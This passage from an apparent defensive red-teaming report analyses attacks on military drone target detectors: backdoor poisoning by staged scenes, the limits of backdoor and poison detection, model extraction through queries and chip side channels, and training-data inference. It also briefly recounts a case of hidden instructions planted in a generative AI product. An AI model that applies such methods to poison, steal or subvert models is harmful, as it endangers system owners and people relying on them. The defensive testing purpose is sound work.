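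If staging works, it is because models learn shortcuts. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a program on hidden backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found that ordinary models can acquire "natural Trojans" without any attacker, for example by associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Staging the tarpaulins would deliberately create a similar shortcut.

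Checking the labels would not expose the attack, because the covered trucks really are civilian. Software that searches for planted triggers may not help either. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data. An analyst who knows the district may have the best chance of detecting the attack, by noticing that unusually many farmers have bought orange tarpaulins.

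However, staged objects may make weak triggers. Reese and colleagues reproduce results for 16 backdoors that competition organizers had planted in one image classifier. Small stickers, such as a smiley face, worked 92 to 98 percent of the time, compared with only 18 to 43 percent for everyday objects in the scene, such as a fork or an apple.

### How much of the drone's data could be poisoned

The poisoned share depends on how the contractor uses old footage. Suppose the drones supply 20,000 labeled images a month, and one in ten shows a civilian truck. The enemy covers 30 trucks. Drones pass over each of them four times a month, and the contractor keeps two images from each pass. That gives 30 × 4 × 2 = 240 poisoned images a month, or 480 in two months. The full archive in the table contains 200,000 older images plus those from the two new months.

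| Training data | All images | Poisoned images | Share of all images | Share of civilian-truck images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest month | 20,000 | 240 | 1.2% | 12% |
| Last two months | 40,000 | 480 | 1.2% | 12% |
| Full archive | 240,000 | 480 | 0.2% | 2% |

The last two columns differ by a factor of ten, and researchers use both measures. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) calls the measure for one class the poison rate and the measure for the whole dataset the effective poisoning rate. A contractor who promises to detect "1 percent poisoning" should specify which measure they mean.

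A poisoned share of 1.2 percent is high enough to take seriously. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the trigger most like a staged scene, a person holding an umbrella overhead. In tests on a YOLOv3 detector, the attack's success rate rose with the poisoned share and leveled off once the share passed 0.9 percent, while normal detection stayed stable. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports success rates of only about 40 to 70 percent for some image classifiers at 1 percent poisoning, and says lower shares generally fail. Based on these results, the tarpaulins might work if the contractor trained only on recent footage, but would probably fail if it used the full archive.

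Other results suggest that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, in which case the archive would offer less protection. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned images worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, the attack weakened once the dataset reached 2 million. *SilentCall* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a 4-billion-parameter language model, after 161 fine-tuning runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples. If the same is true of the drone's detector, 480 poisoned images could be enough even among 240,000.

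But most of these attackers could do more than park trucks under a drone. Because the enemy cannot falsify labels, it would probably also need more poison. The clean-label attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) worked best with 400 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones, a third of the total. To reach that share of the month's civilian-truck images, the enemy would have to cover about 110 trucks, which somebody would probably notice. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reports up to 95.4 percent success with 30 poisoned images out of 4,921, but its attack disguises one picture as another in the image file, which the enemy cannot do from the roadside.

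The strongest evidence against the tarpaulin attack comes from *BadDet+* (2026), which covers several kinds of object detector. Poisoned data alone did not reliably make objects disappear; the attacker also had to change the training procedure. Poisoned data could make detectors mislabel objects, but only on two architectures and only when more than half the data was poisoned. These findings are hard to reconcile with the umbrella result, and the difference may come from the triggers, the detectors or how each study defines the poisoned share. The tarpaulins would probably not hide a missile carrier from the detector. Getting it labeled as a farm truck some of the time seems more plausible, and that could still be worthwhile for an army that sends many vehicles down the road.

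The enemy also has to keep staging its trucks, because later training can erase a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean-up training reduced the success of a simple backdoor to zero in one small language model and below 5 percent in another, although more sophisticated backdoors lasted longer. If the contractor fine-tunes the detector on only the newest month of images, two months of staging in spring may be useless by autumn. If the contractor retrains on the full archive, the old images remain in the training data but make up a smaller share every month.

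### Why a short test seldom reproduces poisoning

A two-week range test is too short to reproduce an enemy attack that runs through staging, collection, labeling, retraining and delivery. Some of the poison may also have been in the data before the testers arrived. Testers could look for its effects in the finished model, but ordinary performance tests would not help. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. To see the backdoor, testers would have to show the model the trigger, which they don't know.

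In the *SilentCall* experiments, whether the backdoor took hold near the minimum amount of poison depended on the random seed, the number that determines the order of the data and other random choices. The training loss, which developers watch to see whether training is going well, did not reveal the backdoor. A single retraining is therefore weak evidence of whether poisoned data can implant a backdoor.

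### What testers can do instead

One solution is to stage the covered trucks on the range. In an afternoon, the team can film them from enough heights and angles to produce at least 1,000 images. It can then mix the images into a copy of the training data as if they had arrived over two months. The team could retrain the detector five times each with 0, 100, 240 and 1,000 of these images, for 20 runs in all, and test every version on a military vehicle under the same tarpaulin. The results would show roughly how many images the enemy needs. This estimate may be too low or too high, because images from one afternoon vary less in light and background than two months of real traffic.

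The team can also test the program's checks by adding known poisoned samples to a copy of the monthly batch and counting how many the reviewers find. The reviewers should not know which batch contains the samples, and the copy must never be used to train a model that flies.

The result of a poisoning test can depend on which poison the testers use. *RPP* (2026) compares methods for finding poisoned images, including spectral signatures, which looks for images that stand out statistically inside the model. Spectral signatures caught 93.1 percent of the images from BadNets, an early attack that pastes a patch on a picture and changes the label, and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of clean ones. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it caught 12.1 percent and wrongly flagged 8.5 percent. In the drone's monthly batch of 20,000 images, the BadNets rates would give the reviewers about 1,330 flagged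 images, 223 of them poisoned. The Narcissus rates would give them about 1,710, only 29 of them poisoned. Testers who seeded only BadNets images would conclude that the check worked well, so the seeded poison should include staged scenes with correct labels.

If the contractor downloads a finished model, there may be no training data to check, and testers have to examine the model itself. TrojAI focused on this case. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, and works best on small models when testers have other models to compare them with. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor, which takes more computing but was arguably more successful. The drone's detector is small enough to run on board and has a new version every month, so weight analysis might suit it, provided the earlier versions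 are clean.

Such scanners also need testing on models with known backdoors. The TrojAI test teams trained clean and backdoored models, kept some of them secret and ran the researchers' scanners on those. Many scanners depended on details of the models their designers had practiced on. In one round with language models, four scanners identified every strong backdoor, but on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the worst of the four scanners did little better than guessing. In an earlier round, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection.

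*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) follows a similar plan with 288 object detectors, of which 72 are clean and 216 have backdoors that make them mislabel objects, miss them or detect ones that aren't there. A drone program could build a smaller set with its own architecture and footage. The set should include many clean models, because almost every real monthly update will be clean. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would raise a false alarm about once a year, and staff might start to ignore it.

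The team can also look for shortcuts directly, which takes less work. It lists objects and colors that appear almost exclusively with one label in recent footage, such as orange stripes with civilian trucks. It then pastes them onto pictures of military vehicles and checks whether the detector changes its answer. This can find accidental shortcuts as well as planted ones, and the enemy can exploit both. Repairing the finished model is unreliable because, according to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. The contractor would do better to add pictures of military vehicles with orange stripes to the training data and retrain the model.

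## Extraction of models and training data from captured or exported systems

An enemy who stages orange tarpaulins for two months cannot tell from the ground whether the detector has learned anything from them. If a drone crashes on the enemy's side of the line, the enemy's engineers may be able to find out by showing its detector a covered missile carrier. They can also use the detector to design roof patterns and search it for clues about its training footage.

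Engineers can copy a model's behavior by sending it inputs and recording its outputs, or they can read its parameters from the hardware, and a captured drone may allow both.

### Copying a model through queries

To copy a model through queries, engineers gather images like those the model normally sees, submit them, and record the labels, boxes and confidence scores that come back. They then train a substitute on the same images, using the recorded outputs in place of human labels. Finally, they measure how often the two models agree on $m$ new images:

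$$F=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i)=f_\theta(x_i)\big]$$

$f$ is the original model and $g$ is the substitute. The bracket equals 1 when their answers match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call $F$ the fidelity of the copy, which is different from its accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time can disagree on as many as 20 percent of images, because their mistakes can fall on different images. Accuracy is enough for an army that only wants its own vehicle detector, but an army that wants to hide trucks from the original model with a roof pattern needs fidelity, because the pattern exploits the original's mistakes.

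The number of queries needed to extract a model depends on the model and on how much each answer reveals. The simplified detector from the discussion of evasion computes its score as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values. If it returned exact scores, 10,001 queries would be enough, with one all-black image to find the constant term and 10,000 images with a single white pixel to find the weights. If it returned only "truck" or "no truck", each answer would reveal at most one bit, and recovering the weights to 8-bit precision would take at least about 80,000 queries.

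Real networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that extend this kind of algebra to neural networks, but also research showing that queries cannot recover a network exactly. One reason is that swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but none of the outputs. Even building a copy that always gives the same answers is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. But the enemy only needs a copy that matches the detector on trucks seen from above. Engineers can also use fewer queries through active learning, choosing each new image for what it is likely to reveal.

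*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that owners of an online model can hinder copying by limiting queries, rounding outputs or adding noise. It also notes that researchers have begun to scale these attacks from small networks to the large ones used in chatbots. Anyone who can buy access to a commercial language model can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. If the drone's assistant runs on a commercial model, enemy engineers could query that model as ordinary customers without going near the ground station.

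None of the owners' limits apply once an enemy has the drone. A detector that processes 25 frames a second can handle 2.16 million queries a day. Recent black-box evasion methods need about 1,000 queries, which would take 40 seconds, while a truck crew would need months. Engineers can run these queries even if the parameters stay encrypted, provided that the drone still starts and they can read its detections.

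### Reading the parameters from the hardware

Extraction is easiest from an unencrypted drive. The engineers copy the model file, work out its format and run it on a computer of the same type. If the file is encrypted, the drone still has to decrypt it before use, so the parameters may be readable in working memory while the detector runs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes how software on the same device can also be used to infer details of a model from its patterns of cache and memory use. Vassilev and colleagues cite the use of Rowhammer, the attack that flips bits in neighboring memory cells, to extract fairly complex image networks.

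If the memory is out of reach, engineers can measure the chip's electromagnetic signal, which varies slightly with the numbers being processed. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered parameters this way from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. An image network computes long sums, adding the product of a parameter and an input at each step. An attacker who knows the inputs and the running total can try every possible value of the next parameter and predict the signal for each:

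$$\hat w_j=\arg\max_{w}\;\Big|\operatorname{corr}\big(H(s_{j-1}+w\,x_j),\,T\big)\Big|$$

Here $s_{j-1}$ is the running total, $x_j$ is the next input, $w$ is the guessed parameter value, $H$ is the number of 1 bits in the new total, and $T$ is the measured signal. The attacker repeats the measurement over many inputs and keeps the guess whose predictions correlate best with the signal, then moves on to the next parameter.

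| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Measurements, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect and align measurements | 11 to 12 days | 2 days |
| Computing time per parameter | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 from two layers | 316 from one layer |

These are very small parts of the target network, which has millions of parameters. According to the *BarraCUDA* paper, extracting the whole model was beyond the team's computing resources but not beyond those of a state. At six minutes each, 5 million parameters would take one machine 57 years, or 1,000 machines about three weeks. The Orin Nano is harder to attack beyond the first layer because the chip adds four products at once. The attacker must then guess four parameters together, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The attacker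 could avoid this by feeding in images that set three of the four inputs to zero, but the team has not shown that this works in deeper layers.

The experiments also favored the attacker, who knew the network's architecture, had an identical computer to practice on, and could choose the exact inputs for 8-bit models. To choose exact inputs on a captured drone, engineers would have to feed images in behind the camera. The practice computer is easy to get, since versions of the Jetson Orin start at $249 and are exempt from the US export controls on data-center chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

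Researchers have also recovered architectures from electromagnetic signals. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) did so for models on graphics chips and used the results to prepare transfer attacks. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), researchers slowed a Jetson Nano's graphics chip to 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its top speed, and had the board send a signal just before each run. Engineers with a captured board could do the same only if they could run their own software on it.

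The newer *Kraken* experiments are closer to what a modern drone would run. The team attacked Tensor Cores, the circuits that most current models use for matrix multiplication, on the Orin Nano. The attack needed fewer measurements than earlier ones because it modeled the energy use of 32 parallel threads instead of one and combined several sums that depend on the same parameter. The target network had only two layers.

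Horvath and colleagues also point out that an attacker may not need every parameter. Some developers adapt an open-source model by changing only a small set of parameters, so an attacker who has the public model needs only those. If the drone's contractor worked this way, extraction could take days of computing instead of years. In an exploratory test, the team picked up signals through glass, from 100 centimeters away, from a desktop graphics card running a language model. That result matters more for the ground station than for the drone.

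### What captured weapons have revealed

Reports from Ukraine show that armies routinely recover AI hardware. Whether they recover working models is much less clear.

The closest case is a Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian officials said the drone's Jetson Orin computer was not encrypted. Experts could view the terrain images it used for navigation and examine its code, which they said showed what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognize. Tom's Hardware reports the same of computers from intact test drones. An investigator who can read the code can probably also copy the model, but neither article reports that anyone copied it or ran a copy.

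Other reports establish less:

- Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, describes an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin in a Shahed drone shot down that June.
- Ukraine Frontlines' *Information from the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine after the 'dissection'* lists the same processor in a V2U drone, with a 128-gigabyte drive and a terrain database.
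- UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack* reports that Russia is trying to add Jetson-based guidance to the Lancet. It does not mention a recovered model.
- In *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*, Ukrainian military intelligence says only that the computer "may indicate" AI.
- UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5* describes a drone that landed almost intact in a field. It navigates by comparing camera images with stored reference images, which does not necessarily involve a trained model.

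In Lenta.ru's *Российские техники взломали ПО украинских дронов* (2025), a Russian technician similarly claims to have taken firmware, the built-in control software, from Ukrainian drones. The claim is unverified and concerns firmware rather than a model.

A red team that examines a captured drone should report exactly how far it got. Finding a suitable computer shows that the drone could run a model, and finding a list of labels shows what the model looks for. To prove that it has recovered the model, the team should run its copy and the drone on the same few hundred images and check that the outputs match.

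### Protecting a model on a drone that may crash

After the *BarraCUDA* team reported its attack, Nvidia recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access. This advice is little help for a drone that flies over enemy territory. The program has several other options, but none offers complete protection.

| Protection | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Copying the model from a drone that is switched off | Reading memory, if the drone can start without an outside key |
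| Secure enclave, a protected area of the processor | Other software reading the key or the model | Queries, and perhaps electromagnetic measurement |
| Key derived from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip | Copying a stored key | Using the original chip to unlock the model |
| Masking and shuffling, which randomize the values or order of calculations | Simple electromagnetic attacks | Queries, and longer measurement campaigns |
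| Erasing the key after a crash | Decrypting the model file | Everything, if the erasure fails |

*A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) warns that small devices have little computing power and battery life to spare for such defenses. Masking slows the detector, for example, so testers would have to check that it still processes images as fast as the camera supplies them.

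If an operator loads the decryption key at launch and the drone holds it only in memory, a drone that loses power contains only an encrypted file. But a drone that restarts in flight would lose its detector. Erasing the key automatically has a similar trade-off. A violent crash may cut the power before the key is erased, while a sensitive trigger may erase it after a hard landing. If losing the radio link triggers erasure, the enemy could disable detectors by jamming. Explosives are not a reliable substitute, since Meduza reports that some of the Russian AI drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact.

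A red team could test these protections by giving a hardware group several grounded drones in different conditions, such as switched off, still running and damaged in a crash. The group would have a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to recover what it could. The result would apply only to that period, because an enemy could keep working for months.

### How one lost drone affects the fleet

Because all the drones run the same model, an enemy that recovers it from one drone has it for the whole fleet. The enemy can then prepare evasion attacks with white-box access instead of relying on a substitute model. It can also run footage of its own trucks through the model to look for ordinary weaknesses. If the detector misses them at dusk, for example, the enemy would not need an adversarial pattern to hide them then.

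Such a loss is likely even if the risk to each drone is low. In a fleet of 200 drones, if each has a 1 percent chance per month of falling into enemy hands in usable condition, the chance of at least one such loss in a given month is about 87 percent. A program with those losses should treat an attacker with a captured drone as the normal case, and test white-box evasion even if the encryption has not been broken so far.

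Frequent updates help, but how much depends on how quickly the enemy works. In The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, researchers who dismantle Russian weapons say they usually need four to six months to develop a working countermeasure. Russian engineers can change the weapon again in two or three months. Those figures cover countermeasures of every kind. A roof pattern might take only days to compute, but the enemy would still have to print it and deliver it to crews. A pattern designed on the September detector would probably be used against the October or November version.

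A pattern designed on a captured model may still work after the model is retrained, because successive versions learn from much of the same footage. The red team can measure this by designing patterns on one month's model and trying them on the next three. If the patterns lose most of their effect after one update, monthly retraining is an effective defense. Giving each drone a different model would also limit the damage from a capture, but the program would have to test every model, and patterns might still transfer between them.

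Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have already adapted to image recognition by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, which are among the Russian drones' targets. The article does not say whether the recovered code prompted this, or whether anyone tested the sheeting against the drone's own software.

### Exported systems

An army that buys the drone has working units, spare parts and manuals, and may keep them for ten or twenty years. Its engineers can reproduce most of the conditions of the laboratory experiments, including weeks of measurement and identical hardware for practice. Erasure triggered by a crash is little use against a buyer, who can study a drone that has not crashed. The buyer may also pass a unit to another government, or change sides.

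The exporter could limit what the buyer gets by supplying a separate model, trained without sensitive footage, and withholding the monthly updates. The export model should not be just a smaller version of the domestic one, since a pattern designed against it might also work on the domestic model. Before a sale, the red team could design patterns with full access to the export model and test them on the domestic detector. If they work, the sale would help anyone who obtains the export model attack the exporter's own fleet.

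Contracts can forbid a buyer from opening the computer, but an exporter would struggle to detect a violation. A watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model's owner, could help prove where a copy came from, but it would not stop a foreign army from using the copy to design camouflage. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* lists watermarking among MITRE's projects against theft.

### Testing whether an image was in the training data

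A model also contains traces of its training data. The simplest membership inference attack classifies an image as training data if the model's loss on it is low. This is weak evidence when the image is easy, such as a clear picture of a parked truck, because any model can have a low loss on it, whether or not it was trained on that image.

The LiRA attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, takes account of this. The attacker trains a number of shadow models on similar data, some with the candidate image and some without it. Each model gives the image a score $s$, based on its confidence in the correct label. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group of scores and compares them at the score from the real model:

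$$\Lambda=\frac{p(s\mid\text{image in the training set})}{p(s\mid\text{image not in the training set})}$$

Suppose the scores average 6 for shadow models that trained on the image and 4 for those that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 6.5 from the real model is then about 20 times as likely if the image was in its training set as if it was not.

The attacker still has to choose a threshold for the ratio, above which an image is flagged as training data. Suppose the attacker has 10,000 images of military sites, of which 100 were in the training set, and the scores for every image follow the distributions above. A threshold of 5 classifies 84 percent of each group correctly. It flags 84 training images but also about 1,570 others, so about 95 percent of the flags are wrong. With a threshold high enough to flag only one in 1,000 of the other images, the attacker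 would find about 14 training images and wrongly flag about ten others.

The stricter test finds fewer training images, but the enemy can act on its results. Testers should therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent, instead of average accuracy. With 200 images that were not in the training set, the expected number of false alarms at that rate is only 0.2, so the team would need 10,000 or more such images and should choose them from separate flights.

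Membership inference may be of limited use against a military detector, since the enemy must already have the image it wants to test. It could plausibly have commercial satellite pictures or leaked footage, but not most of what the drones record. The enemy would also need enough similar images to train its shadow models.

### What the enemy could learn about the training data

An attacker can use property inference to estimate the makeup of a model's training data without having the original images. Vassilev and colleagues cite some methods that use full access to the model and others that use only queries. One of the query methods recovers the exact share of examples with a given property. Poisoning the data can make the estimate more accurate, so an enemy who poisons it by staging scenes and later captures a drone might learn more than one who only captures the drone. *Securing AI Systems*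 (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists property inference among the attacks that ATLAS does not show, so planners could easily miss it.

In model inversion, the attacker works back from a model to an image. One approach is to adjust an image until the model is highly confident that it shows, say, a missile carrier. The resulting image is representative of the class and resembles the training images, but does not copy any of them. Other researchers have reconstructed actual training examples from a model's parameters, but Vassilev and colleagues describe this only for fairly simple classifiers. A detector trained on hundreds of thousands of aerial images is a much harder target.

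Often the enemy has an easier way to get the same information.

| What the enemy wants to know | Easiest method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicles the drone looks for | Read the list of labels | Investigators reported reading target types from a Russian drone |
| When the drone cannot see them | Run the captured detector on darker, blurrier or smaller images | Follows directly from having a working detector |
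| Where the owners collected footage | Read any stored maps, then try property or membership inference | Stored terrain images in Russian drones; inference results from civilian data |
| What a target's signature looks like to the model | Model inversion | Civilian models |

The labels alone could be damaging. If they include a missile carrier that the enemy thought was hidden, the enemy learns that someone has seen it. With exported systems, the greater concern may be what they reveal about the exporter's own vehicles. A detector that distinguishes friendly tanks from hostile ones contains information about how the friendly tanks look, and a radar version could help a buyer recognize them at night.

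The evidence for inference attacks comes from civilian data, such as genomic records and image collections. Models trained on military footage might leak more, because the footage may contain many pictures of a few rare vehicles, or less, because it shows each vehicle from many angles. A defense program can test this by attacking its own model, since it knows which images the contractor used for training.

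Differential privacy, which usually works by adding noise during training, limits what an attacker can learn about any single record. Adding one record can make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, where $\varepsilon$ is a parameter that sets the strength of the protection. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is an increase of at most about 11 percent. But the drones may have recorded 50 frames of the same airfield, and for a group of 50 records the limit rises to $e^{5}$, or about 148 times, which offers hardly any protection. The contractor would have to protect all the footage from a site as one record, which requires more noise and would probably make the detector less accurate. For a few sensitive sites, it may be better to leave the footage out of the training set.

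## Conventional cyber intrusion compared with attacks on the model

A thief with the right password could copy the drone's training footage straight from the contractor's server, which would be much easier than inferring its contents from a captured model. The same thief could also change the footage, its labels or the finished detector. A red team that spends most of its time on roof patterns has the wrong priorities if stolen passwords and unpatched servers offer the easiest way in.

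### The argument for testing the network first

In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, the study committee held that the most likely risks come through cyber access to an AI component's data, model, software or output. It added that traditional threats, such as insiders and network flaws, often outweigh the new ones that AI brings. The committee also found that attacks in the research literature assume unimpeded access to the model, which an enemy would be unlikely to get on a deployed Air Force system with normal protections.

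The National Academies committee reasoned that an AI component is software that runs on data, so it shares the weaknesses of the computers around it. This expert judgment is sensible, but it is not based on a count of actual attacks. The finding about access also assumes that the system stays in friendly hands. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, network protections cannot keep the enemy's engineers away from its model. The committee acknowledged another exception, that attacks designed on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one.

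The evidence is more direct for weapons in general. The Government Accountability Office's 2018 report on weapon cybersecurity drew on Department of Defense tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems then under development, often with simple tools, and defenders seldom noticed the intrusions. Some program officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. The tests are old, and although they show that intruders could often get in, they provide little evidence of what an intruder would do to a model afterward.

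More recent evidence comes from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as methods that compute gradients, and sometimes better. The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training text to discover a product's internal functions. It then planted hidden instructions that made the product write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

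One of the five case studies by Bullwinkel and colleagues involves no attack on a model. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, so an attacker could upload a malicious file that made the service send requests to internal systems. The paper describes this attack with three ATT&CK techniques and none from ATLAS. The other four cases all begin with the ATLAS entry for access through a model's interface. The cases are illustrations, so they cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary software flaws matter, and none involves a sensor in the field.

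### What "real attackers" have done

Microsoft's team took one of its lessons from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), written by academics and security staff at companies including Meta. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples. They also examined the commercial phishing detector mentioned in the discussion of evasion, with its cropped and blurred web pages. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, according to their slides (the NIST taxonomy gives 4,600). Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data.

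The other two cases from Apruzzese and colleagues concern how much effort an attack takes. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones, which do not all use machine learning, block most bulk attacks before deep learning is used. Attackers have to get past every layer and may receive no usable feedback. In a 2021 contest to sneak phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, as researchers usually do, therefore does not measure the attacker's time, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider more important.

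The phishers got past the detector by showing it pages that used old tricks, not by breaking into it, so none of this shows that intrusion is the greater threat. The military equivalent is hiding a truck under a net, which attacks the model's input without any computation. A planner who takes the paper's title seriously should shift at least as much effort from optimized patterns to simple concealment as to conventional intrusion.

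Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They write that real attackers may compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could reveal it. Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relied on their observation that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Attackers can also optimize against a model without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the most successful one and repeats. A defense that only hides the gradients would not be enough to stop this attacker.

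### Attacks that need no break-in

A battlefield sensor takes in whatever the enemy puts in front of it, which is the best reply to the network-first argument. The National Academies committee agreed that camouflage, concealment and deception could corrupt both operational and training data even when cyber defenses are strong. It wanted red teams to study one scenario in which the enemy never breaches the network and another in which the enemy tries to breach it and then attacks the model from inside.

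Its main remedy fits the second scenario better. The committee recommended zero trust, an approach in which every user, device and program has to prove its identity and its right to each resource, and thought this could cover much, if not all, of an AI system's attack surface. That is too optimistic for the drone, because confirming that a picture came from the drone's own camera doesn't confirm that the farm truck in it is really a farm truck.

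Some weapons are also hard to reach through a network. ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* describes an August event where the laboratory presented target detection that processes sensor data without an internet connection. An intruder would have to reach such a system through its supplier, maintenance computers or updates.

The US Army is connecting more of its equipment. Between May and August 2026 it ran Operation Jailbreak, which brought contractors together to make drones, sensors and weapons from different manufacturers exchange data. According to Military Times' *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (2026), 50 companies attended the first event and 70 the second, and the Army began fielding some of the connections in the Central Command area within 30 days of the first. A shared network could let an intruder move from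 one company's device to another's. If a drone's test plan excludes network attacks because the drone flies without a data link, the test team should find out whether anyone plans to add one.

Few attacks on military models have been reported, partly because of secrecy and partly because these attacks leave different traces from network intrusions. An intruder may leave entries in a login record, which investigators can look for months later. An attack that makes a model miss a truck leaves only footage that nobody had a reason to watch. Public records therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that come through the network, though no one knows by how much.

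### What SABER has produced so far

DARPA's SABER program, the successor to GARD, is meant to supply some of the missing evidence. The program page, *SABER*, states that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown". Researchers had shown that the attacks work, but mostly in laboratories, with complete control over the data, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

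The SABER program is building a red team that combines cyber intrusion with attacks on the model. The Debrief's *Pentagon Warns AI Warfare Risks Unknown, Launches SABER Program* lists adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare techniques among the program's methods. Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model, and that an enemy could also manipulate the environment, the sensors, the data pipeline or the links between them.

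Bastian described a program of about two years in four stages:

1. Four months to finalize the plan and the experiments.
2. Nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, in which the red team attacks, reviews its results and develops new methods.
3. The same again with drones.
4. A final stage to write up the lessons and procedures.

In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, given that the ground vehicle has color cameras and lidar and the drone has color and thermal cameras. DARPA answered that the red team would need to consider effects on multiple sensors. A printed pattern that fools the color camera may therefore achieve little if the thermal camera still detects the engine.

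DARPA also plans to give the red team different amounts of information about the system under test. This could help compare intrusion with attacks on the model, because it would show how much an enemy gains by stealing information first. Suppose a physical attack succeeds in 30 percent of runs when the team knows only what the vehicle looks like, and in 70 percent when it has the model. Protecting the model file would then be an important defense against camouflage. If the rates were 30 and 35 percent, theft would be less of a concern, at least as preparation for evasion.

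The public record since then consists mostly of contracts. BidPulsar lists an award of about $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin on February 1, 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead development of physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. The three awards total about $12.6 million.

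None of the companies' announcements includes a test result. If Bastian's schedule started with the February award, the ground-vehicle exercises would end around March 2027 and the drone exercises around the end of that year. DARPA may also keep the most useful findings secret. Planners who must write a test plan before the exercises end will need to rely on judgment and their own tests.

### A chain that begins with a stolen password

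An enemy can attack both the network and the model. Suppose an intruder wants the drone fleet to mistake missile carriers for buses, and starts by targeting one of the contractor's annotators. The table lists the entries closest to this attack in both MITRE catalogs.

| Step | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| A false login page captures the annotator's password | Phishing | Phishing |
| The intruder logs in as the annotator | Valid Accounts | Valid Accounts |
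| The intruder searches the labeling system for missile carriers | Data from Information Repositories | Data from Information Repositories |
| The intruder relabels ten of the month's 40 carriers as buses | Stored Data Manipulation | Poison Training Data |
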